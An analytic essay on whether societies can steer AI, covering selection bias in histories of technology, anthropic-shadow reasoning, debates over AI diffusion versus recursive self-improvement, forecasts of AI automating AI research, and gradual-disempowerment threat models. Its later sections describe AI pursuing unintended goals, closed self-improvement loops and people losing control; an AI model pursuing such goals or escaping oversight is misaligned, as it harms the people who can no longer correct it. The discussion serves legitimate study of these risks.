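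It is reasonable to wait before judging a general-purpose technology, because its full benefits arrive only after people have reorganised the economy around it, for instance by moving workers into factories (IMF, 2025). In 1800 it was too early to judge steam power. But if people wait to judge each case until it has turned out well, they can never record a failure, because they will count a case that is still going badly, such as carbon emissions, as unfinished. It would be fairer to fix the period in advance, at perhaps 50 years from wide use, and to count what happened to people in the meantime.

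### Histories from the winners' side

Between the world wars, aircraft designers switched from wood to metal. Historians of aviation treated the switch as progress and regarded designers who kept using wood as eccentric. Edgerton argues that wood was not inferior, and that designers switched because they believed metal was the material of the future, a belief historians later adopted. Britain's wooden Mosquito was a successful aircraft in the Second World War. *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, published in Technology's Stories, argues more generally that historians who ignore the alternatives implicitly endorse the path that was taken.

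Historians who assume the winning design was the best tend to see its opponents as backward. Edgerton argues that every society has to resist most inventions, since it cannot adopt them all. Historians may sometimes mistake useful pressure for stubbornness, or call a change progress when it mainly helped manufacturers. Losers also leave fewer documents. Courts kept the records of the witch trials, and shipowners and merchants wrote most of the records of the slave trade.

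### False alarms and forgotten warnings

Some prominent optimists about AI cite past fears of new technologies. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the investor Marc Andreessen traced the fear of AI to the ancient myth of Prometheus and fire. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a public debate the same year that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people had once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The implied argument is that people usually exaggerate the dangers of new technologies, so they are probably exaggerating the dangers of AI.

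These lists of past fears about technology include only technologies that turned out to be tolerable. They leave out Yandell Henderson's warning about leaded petrol, for example, because he was right. The examples therefore show only that people exaggerated the dangers of technologies that proved safe, and we could apply that to AI only if we already knew that AI would prove safe. Arguing from a handful of disasters that AI will be another has the same flaw, because those examples were chosen for turning out badly.

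Even the famous false alarms were partly true. The blogger algon33 points out that machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution, and books did make people value memorisation less. The blogger also thinks that these changes were worth it on balance and that the warnings were often vague and overdone. These views are compatible, since the handloom weavers were right about their own future even though most of their great-grandchildren were better off.

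Warnings can also look false because people acted on them. If the ozone layer recovers as expected, somebody will probably cite the warnings about it as a false alarm.

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that governments regulated something harmless. They judged only four to be false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. They concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings.

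That conclusion goes too far, partly because of how Hansen and Tickner defined a false alarm. A case counted only if a government had regulated and scientists were later highly confident that there was no danger. Fears that coffee caused pancreatic cancer, or that the measles vaccine caused autism, did not qualify because no regulator had acted on them. Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria in an earlier version of the study could label nonexistent risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Some cases that Hansen and Tickner considered unsettled now look more like false alarms. One was whether mobile phones cause brain tumours, and a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link in 2024. The study does show that many well-known warnings dismissed as false alarms were not, but it can't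 show what share of all warnings were false, because its cases came from writers who were looking for overreaction.

### How far the filters can mislead

Suppose societies have steered 12 of 20 important technologies well, a success rate of 60%. Suppose also that a success has a 90% chance of appearing in the histories and a failure has a 30% chance. On average, the histories would include 10.8 successes (12 × 0.9) and 2.4 failures (8 × 0.3). A reader would see 10.8 successes in 13.2 cases, or 82%.

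Studying more technologies wouldn't help. With 200 instead of 20, the reader would still find that 82% went well, and would be more confident of it. The correction is easy if we know how strong the filter is. Here good cases are three times as likely to get into the histories, so the filter triples the odds of success from 12:8 to 36:8, and dividing by three recovers the true odds. With the same filter, histories in which half the cases went well could come from a world where only a quarter did. But nobody knows how strong the filter really is for technologies, and the 90% and 30% are only illustrative.

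*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) could measure such a filter in medicine because American drug companies must register trials in advance if they want to use them to get a drug approved. Of 105 trials of antidepressants, the regulator judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 98% of the positive trials but only 48% of the others, which raised the apparent success rate from 50% to 68%. Ten of the negative trials were published as positive, with unfavourable results left out or a secondary result presented as the main one. This raised the rate to 81%, close to the imaginary figure for technologies. Only four of the 77 published trials stated clearly that the drug had done no better than a placebo, and other researchers cited positive trials about three times as often as negative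 ones.

De Vries and colleagues describe antidepressants as an effective treatment that looked better in the literature than it was. Similarly, if we find that the historical record of technology favors successes, we should lower our estimate of success without concluding that the successes were imaginary.

### How little a clean record proves

Even an unfiltered record may contain too few cases to exclude a serious danger. Suppose 20 technologies each had the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and none did. If that chance were 14%, the probability of no catastrophes would be 0.86^20, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the clean record therefore rules out only risks above about 14% per technology.

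Fourteen per cent is the upper limit. If every level of risk had seemed equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession would give a best guess of one in 22, or 4.5%, for the chance that the next technology ends in catastrophe. Most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take 299 technologies without a catastrophe. Some economists recognise only three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, and three without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk as high as 63%.

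These figures also assume that every technology carries the same risk. If more powerful technologies carry more risk, the calculation gives too much weight to a clean record from weaker ones.

### Catastrophes that nobody could look back on

The historical record could never include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to find it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate such risks from past frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate them. "Anthropic" refers to effects that arise because observers have to exist in order to observe anything. The paper is about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but people use the same argument against taking comfort in the fact that no technology has ended the world yet.

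In one example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life survives one eruption in ten. Out of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption in the first period and 50 have one, but life survives on only 5 of those 50. Among the 55 planets that still have observers, 5 have had an eruption, or one in eleven. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' history.

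Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should correct their estimates upward. He begins with a man, Jacob, who repeatedly tosses a coin of unknown bias while his dog watches. Whenever the coin lands heads, the dog has a known chance of barking, but it never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads. He should estimate the bias from the count, as he would without a dog. In the volcano case, an eruption corresponds to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark.

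Thomas then imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth. She could have discovered a fatal eruption on Earth if one had happened, but she finds none. She estimates the rate of eruptions from their observed frequency, as Jacob did with heads. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same evidence about volcanoes. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack, and that has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. So Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill, although he could not have survived a fatal eruption to observe it. On Thomas's view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had other evidence.

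A numerical example shows where the supposed correction goes wrong. Suppose life has lasted eleven periods with one eruption, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in eleven. Life would last that long about 0.14% of the time if the chance were one in two and 39% of the time if it were one in eleven, so survival favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1. Among planets where life survived, a history with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as common if the chance is one in two, which favours the higher chance. Together, these two factors favour the lower chance by 72 to 1, the same ratio as if the eruptions were coin tosses. As Thomas reads them, Ćirković and colleagues count the factor of 3.9 and neglect the factor of 280, though he admits that he finds their exact position hard to decipher.

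The step from Jacob to Jill is the most disputable. The number of people who ever live depends on the eruptions but not on Jacob's coin, and some theories of how to reason about one's own existence treat that difference as relevant. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay, reaches much the same conclusion as Thomas but finds that the effect would return under two assumptions. One is that there are a very large number of inhabited planets. The other, which looks arbitrary, is that people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history.

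The same essay has a good example of why survival is informative. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If he had learned nothing from surviving, he would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But before the first round, a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of living through both, compared with about one in 1,000 for a player who plans to switch.

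Thomas also explains why his argument does not defend ordinary survivorship bias. Suppose a researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence for the diet, because the researcher looked only for people who had lived to 100. If the researcher had chosen ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence. The usual lists of well-managed technologies resemble the group of centenarians, because their compilers chose the cases after seeing how they turned out.

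If Thomas is right, survival is real evidence of safety, and the upper limit on risk after twenty clean trials stays at 14%, even though someone had to survive to count them. A long record is very informative about a steady natural risk. Thomas discusses a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, in which 200,000 years of human survival support a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. Records for dangerous technologies are much shorter. There have been 81 years without a nuclear attack since 1945, and the same method gives an upper limit of about 3.6% on the yearly risk. A technology that does not exist yet has no record, and Thomas says that people have little to go on when a catastrophe would be of a new kind.

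### Distortions in the other direction

Journalists report a dam bursting but rarely mention the thousands that hold. Historians likewise have little to write about when an engineer corrects a dangerous flaw before a product goes on sale, or when an official's safety standard works for fifty years. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the public also has a pessimistic bias and underestimates how well the economy is doing. A reader who learns about technology mainly from scandals would underestimate how often things go right.

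If the chances in the earlier example were reversed, so that bad cases had a 90% chance of entering the record and good ones 30%, the same 20 technologies would yield an average of 3.6 recorded successes and 7.2 recorded failures. The success rate would appear to be 33%, although the true rate is 60%. This objection applies to any collection of disasters, including one of slave ships, cotton gins and leaded petrol.

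People overlook humble technologies too. In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, Edgerton (2007) complains that the standard stories cover only big, visible technologies around the time they were new. His book gives an example of a benefit that may have gone unrecorded. Between the wars, a British doctor claimed that the country could save 1.67% of its national income by treating leg ulcers with an elastic plaster instead of bed rest. Nobody knows whether the treatment saved that much, but if it did, Edgerton writes, the plaster was surely one of the most important British technologies of the century.

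These unrecorded benefits support the benefit claim but not the pressure claim, because no one had to campaign for the plaster. The more important omissions for the pressure claim are dangers that regulators or unions prevented so early that hardly anyone remembers them.

### Which technologies should AI be compared with?

The choice of comparison group can matter more than all the other filters. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the dispute over whether AI will transform society as largely a disagreement about the history of technology, including which period to look at and what shape progress has taken. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, starts from the exponential improvement of computer chips and extends the curve back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Such curves have a mixed record. In 1909 the historian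 Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Some advocates of slowing AI down argue that "technology" is not a useful category for forecasting, because it includes ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, which have little in common except that they apply knowledge. They say AI could just as well be grouped with weapons, or with the arrival of a new intelligent species. They add that optimists who list technologies people were wrong to fear tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which are also technologies.

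Critics of this view reply that nobody can yet test an AI more capable than people, so a forecaster has to start with a broad group of cases. Narrow groups contain few cases, and a forecaster can easily pick one that gives the answer they want. A milder reply treats "new technology is usually good" as a sensible presumption that strong evidence can override, like "lying is usually wrong". Some who hold this milder position still think the risk from AI is unacceptably high, because the stakes are large and a mistake would be hard to reverse.

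Both sides have a point. Suppose five of 1,000 inventions caused a catastrophe, and all five were among the ten that could affect millions of people at once. The risk is 0.5% across all the inventions and 50% among those ten. The 50% is more relevant, since the 0.5% mostly describes things like hair clips. But the 50% is also much less precise, because five cases in ten are compatible with a true risk of anywhere from about 19% to 81%. And if somebody chose those ten after learning which inventions went wrong, the 50% is useless as an estimate of risk.

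A forecaster can reduce this distortion by selecting past technologies based on features that people could have known at the start. For forecasts about steering, the useful features are probably the conditions that help pressure work, such as visible harm and reversible mistakes. Two technologies that share these conditions make a better comparison than two that are alike only in having transformed the economy.

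### What a fair sample would require

Edgerton's remedy is to study all the inventions of a given time, whether or not they later succeeded, which requires a list made at the time. One possible source is the catalogues of the 1851 Great Exhibition in London, which the economist Petra Moser has used to study how patent laws affect invention. A researcher could draw entries at random, follow each for a fixed number of years and record whether anyone put pressure on it and what difference that made. She would have to publish these rules before looking at the outcomes. Evidence from medicine suggests that this helps. De Vries and colleagues found that drug companies had published all 25 of the antidepressant trials that finished in 2004 or later, as registration requirements tightened, including nine that were negative.

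She would also have to compare each technology with the best alternative to it. The economic historian Robert Fogel did this for American railways, as Edgerton recounts, by asking how people would have moved goods with canals and wagons. He found that railways had added less than 5% to the country's output in 1890, so without them the economy would have reached the same level only a year or two later. Crediting railways with the full value of everything the trains carried would have greatly overstated their contribution.

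Nobody appears to have drawn such a sample to study steering, and a sample of general-purpose technologies could never be large. Exhibition catalogues list thousands of locks and ploughs but very few inventions on the scale of the steam engine. If a fair sample of 20 general-purpose technologies contained 12 that societies had steered well, the underlying success rate could be from about 36% to 81%.

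## Will AI spread slowly enough for institutions to respond?

Societies took decades to deal with factory labour, leaded petrol and smoke from power stations. If AI spreads as gradually as steam and electricity did, voters, courts and regulators may have about as long to find and correct the problems it causes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will spread gradually. Critics reply that AI could become dangerous before it has spread at all.

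### The argument from slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into stages that run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies turn those methods into products. People and organisations then change how they work to use the products, a stage called diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods have improved quickly, but argue that AI does little good or harm until the later stages, which are slower.

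Safety is one reason AI is slow to spread. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew. Mistakes like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. The risk of harm also slows learning. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of practice because their errors can kill people.

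Habits and organisations delay adoption further, even where errors are harmless. Factory owners, for example, took forty years to benefit much from electricity. "Diffusion occurs over decades, not years," Narayanan and Kapoor write, and they conclude that society will have many chances to step in. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence after a poor safety record and fell behind its more careful rival, Waymo.

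One weakness of this argument is that institutions may not use the time that slow diffusion gives them. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarises the essay as arguing that technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining. For coal-fired power stations, that period lasted more than 80 years. AI could follow this normal pattern and still harm a great many people before regulation caught up.

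Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified what would count against their view. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan (2026) made that condition part of the main argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, where he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to remain the bottleneck, though they say those institutions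 need serious reform.

### How far AI has spread

A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. A year later, the survey's researchers put these figures at about 55% and nearly 6%. The US Census Bureau found that a little under a fifth of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025. By late 2026, more than a billion people worldwide were using AI.

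These figures show that people gained access to AI quickly but changed how they work much more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Thompson likewise noted in May 2026 that American economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. In a November talk, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Vinsel told fellow historians that the way people are taking up generative AI is so normal that it is boring.

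But companies can sometimes change how people use a technology without requiring them to learn anything. For almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as proof that access is different from use. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to a thinking model automatically when a question seemed to need it. Factory owners in 1900 could not have their floor plans changed automatically in this way.

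Programming has changed fastest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in May 2026 that Claude was writing 80% of the code the company added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Narayanan argued in September that this supports his view, because many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they still employ engineers, they release new versions only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. That is a fair point about the wider economy, but it is less reassuring about a company that builds AI.

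### Utah lets an AI prescribe

The essay's argument about safety should hold best in medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that Utah now allows an AI from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The company calls this a first in the United States. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

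Much of this fits the essay. The company needed the state's permission, and the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and after that check only a weekly sample.

The loosening depends on the number of patients, not on time, so its speed is harder to reconcile with a diffusion that takes decades. If the service took on 50 patients a day, it would reach the weekly checks in ten days. Five hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare mistakes. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 0.6%, by the same method that gave an upper limit of 14% for twenty technologies without a catastrophe. A rate that high would be unacceptable for a blood thinner, though it may be acceptable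 for acne cream.

Utah approved the pilot 18 months after Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. One small pilot doesn't refute their prediction, but it shows that officials partly control the safety limit on AI's spread and can lift it when they see a benefit, such as cheaper care or new business for their state.

### Danger before diffusion

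In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". Alexander helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, much of his disagreement with them is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. A company that uses AI this way does not have to wait for hospitals, law firms or schools to adopt AI.

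Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the system, so better technical design cannot remove them. If a new drug takes two years to discover and eight years to test on patients, making discovery 100 times faster with AI would still leave a total of just over eight years. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has similarly said that even self-improving AI could not learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates.

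The drug example works because drugs have to go through human trials. AI research has fewer steps like that. Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to develop a new model, with nine months spent on programming and analysis and three on waiting for computers to finish. If AI made the programming and analysis nine times faster, the model would take four months. The wait for computers would still take three of those months, but the laboratory would be working three times as fast while the rest of the economy carried on as before. In the election example, a fixed date delays the public's response to a harm as much as it delays the technology.

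Alexander's argument matters most if a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less clear that the model was much better at finding them. So the risk existed while hardly anyone had access. Anthropic also showed that a company can hold a model back, but only briefly. In June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

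Critics add that average use is a poor guide to some dangers. A new farming method changes the food supply only when most farmers adopt it, but a few people with a capable model could break into a hospital's computers or design a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience to such threats, for example by fixing software flaws and monitoring for disease. These defences also have to spread, and an old hospital computer may run for years without an update.

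Narayanan now considers AI self-improvement a proper subject for regulation. In his September comments he called a closed loop, with no people involved in the research, a better target than computing power. He still expects people to remain essential, because they will keep the work that nobody can specify as a task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Kapoor thought that the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects, but he now concedes that it could be.

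### How much research does AI do already?

AI has become very good at the parts of research that are easy to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

AI has been less successful at original research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time, and the best result achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. Both tests are already a little out of date because they used models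 from a few months ago.

The most direct estimate of AI's effect on a laboratory's progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In a November 2026 report commissioned by Anthropic, METR compared the company's recent progress on a broad index of benchmarks with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to help from AI. On those figures, progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before if Anthropic had not used AI.

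*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and nobody credited AI programmers because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have made the same gain a year later. The difference matters for forecasting because a better training method speeds up progress once, whereas self-improvement could keep speeding it up.

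### What the November forecasts measure

Later that month OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), a record of the company's progress in pretraining since 2022. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

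*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to this record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling by about 2% a year to falling by about 14%.

The data cover only 13 models from one company, tested on a small sample of its own code, and don't cover the later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, although o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the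 models improved much more in other ways.

The acceleration may also partly reflect catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the line will flatten. Continued steep falls through 2027 would make this explanation much less likely.

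The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", forecasts when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. The group's forecasters all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

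These forecasts are informed judgements based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so they are probably too early if nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic. The forecasters moved their dates a long way in a few months and may well move them again. Others who follow the field closely see less reason to expect a runaway process. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expected a year or more of rapid progress but no sudden takeoff. Neither the loss data nor the AI Futures Project's dates measure how quickly hospitals, schools or most firms will adopt AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about diffusion even if the data and dates are accurate.

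### Past lags and future dates

The table counts each past response lag forward from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the wide use of generative AI began.

| Past case | Response lag | When an equal lag for AI would end |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on chlorofluorocarbons | 13 years | 2035 |
| First national age limit for social media | 18 years | 2040 |
| First Factory Act with serious enforcement | 64 years | 2086 |
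| American ban on leaded petrol | 71 years | 2093 |

If AI can replace the best AI researchers by the end of 2027, it will reach that point eight years before even the shortest of these lags would end. The treaty on chlorofluorocarbons also had nearly every condition in its favour.

The AI Futures Project's date, the end of 2027, is about thirteen months away. If that estimate is too short by a factor of five, the event would come in about five and a half years, in the spring of 2032, which is still before 2035. Thompson reports a less aggressive forecast from Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to improve itself by 2028. If he means the end of that year, a fivefold error would move the date to around the spring of 2037, which would leave enough time for a response as quick as the one to chlorofluorocarbons. To leave as much time as Britain took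 to respond to factory labour, the AI Futures Project's estimate would have to be too short by a factor of more than fifty. If its estimate is instead five times too long, the event would come in February 2027.

A fivefold error in the forecast matters less for harms that come from wide use, such as lost jobs or bad medical advice. If organisations take twenty or thirty years to absorb advanced AI, institutions would have roughly as long to respond as they had with electricity, whether the laboratories finish in one year or five. For harms that could begin inside a laboratory, nearly all the time to respond comes before the forecast date.

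Past lags need not recur, and societies have sometimes responded much faster. After computerised trading contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices in May 2010, regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares within weeks. They could act quickly because the damage was obvious, a few exchanges could make the change, and it was easy to reverse. Lawmakers have also started earlier with AI than with most technologies, and some AI laws are already in force. But passing a law may not be enough to correct a problem. Many Australian children still use social media despite a law meant to keep them off it.

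Regulators also need to know what AI systems can do. A lack of independent measurements delayed action on leaded petrol by decades. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Laboratories could avoid the problem of dates by tying the next step in development to how ready people are for it. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits for pretraining loss, and that each promise not to pass a limit until it can better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve, but warned that pretraining loss does not reflect what models learn in later training. A laboratory that had reached its limit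 could keep making its models more capable through later training, and meanwhile look for better ways to train the next one.

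## Would people keep the power to steer advanced AI?

Having time to respond to AI helps only if people can make companies and governments act. In many cases where pressure worked, the people applying it had something powerful people needed. British employers needed workers who could leave for better pay, members of Congress from farming districts needed farmers' votes, and South Africa's power company expected black citizens to choose the next government. Advanced AI could do most paid work, so it might take away much of this leverage. Unlike a power grid, it may also pursue goals its makers did not intend, and some mistakes with it might be impossible to correct.

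### How people could lose their leverage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make similar arguments, which rest on four premises:

1. Companies and governments serve ordinary people largely because they depend on them.
2. AI will become able to replace people in nearly all the roles that make them necessary.
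3. Competition will push companies and governments to replace them.
4. People whom nobody needs will be unable to protect their interests, even if they keep their formal rights.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. So the economy consists mostly of people making things for one another. Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this everyday dependence on people may protect them more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence".

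Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI may be able to do that other work too. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff first, then cut more senior jobs as AI improves. Workers may get little warning from their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do everything.

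A company that waits for a person to approve each decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human soldiers may fear a neighbour that uses machines. Drago and Laine give an ancient example of how military technology can concentrate or spread power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantries, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

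Drago and Laine use schools to illustrate what happens to people whom nobody needs. A government that taxes wages recovers some of its spending on schools because educated people earn more, but a government that relies on taxes from AI companies does not. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but that doesn't give anyone with money a reason to fund the school. The government could support people with regular payments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the government while it no longer depended on them.

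People could lose the power to steer advanced AI even if nobody plots against the public and the AI systems all do exactly as their owners ask. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war or a financial crash could interrupt it, though perhaps only for a few years.

### Why rulers shared power in the first place

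In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) had already reached a similar conclusion from the history of democracy. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about the last 200. He explains the change with a theory by Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, in which the rich resist democracy because poor voters might take their property. In farming societies, most of that property was land, which is easy to divide. A factory is much harder to divide. Its owner can also threaten to build the next one abroad, and he benefits from schools that train his workers. Growing cities and mass armies also made it more dangerous to refuse people the vote.

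Automation could reverse most of the conditions that may have helped democracy spread. If machines did the work and the fighting, employers and governments would lose little when people went on strike or refused to serve in the army, and machines could also break up protests. The rich would have more to fear from elections, since a large population living on welfare payments would have good reason to vote for redistribution. Garfinkel thinks a major decline in democracy over the coming centuries is more likely than not, though he warns that theories about why democracy spread are very hard to confirm.

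Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason rulers gave way. Part of his evidence is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test, because an unarmed crowd can still bring a capital to a halt. He gives more weight to war and education. Most European laws granting universal suffrage came around the time of major wars, when governments needed willing soldiers and more taxes.

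This disagreement matters less for AI than one might expect, since AI could replace both soldiers and educated workers and make revolts easier to suppress. It still affects what to watch for, because if governments extended the vote mainly to fill their armies, autonomous weapons threaten democracy more than office automation does.

### Are oil states a fair comparison?

Some governments already get most of their money, usually from oil, without needing their citizens to work. Drago and Laine use these "rentier states" to predict what governments would do with income from AI. They compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very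 poor while the president's circle kept the money.

Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis gained because they still had some leverage. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

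Two countries can't establish a general rule, and researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) used records going back to 1800 and found no general "resource curse". Most of the resource-dependent countries in the study had become more democratic over time.

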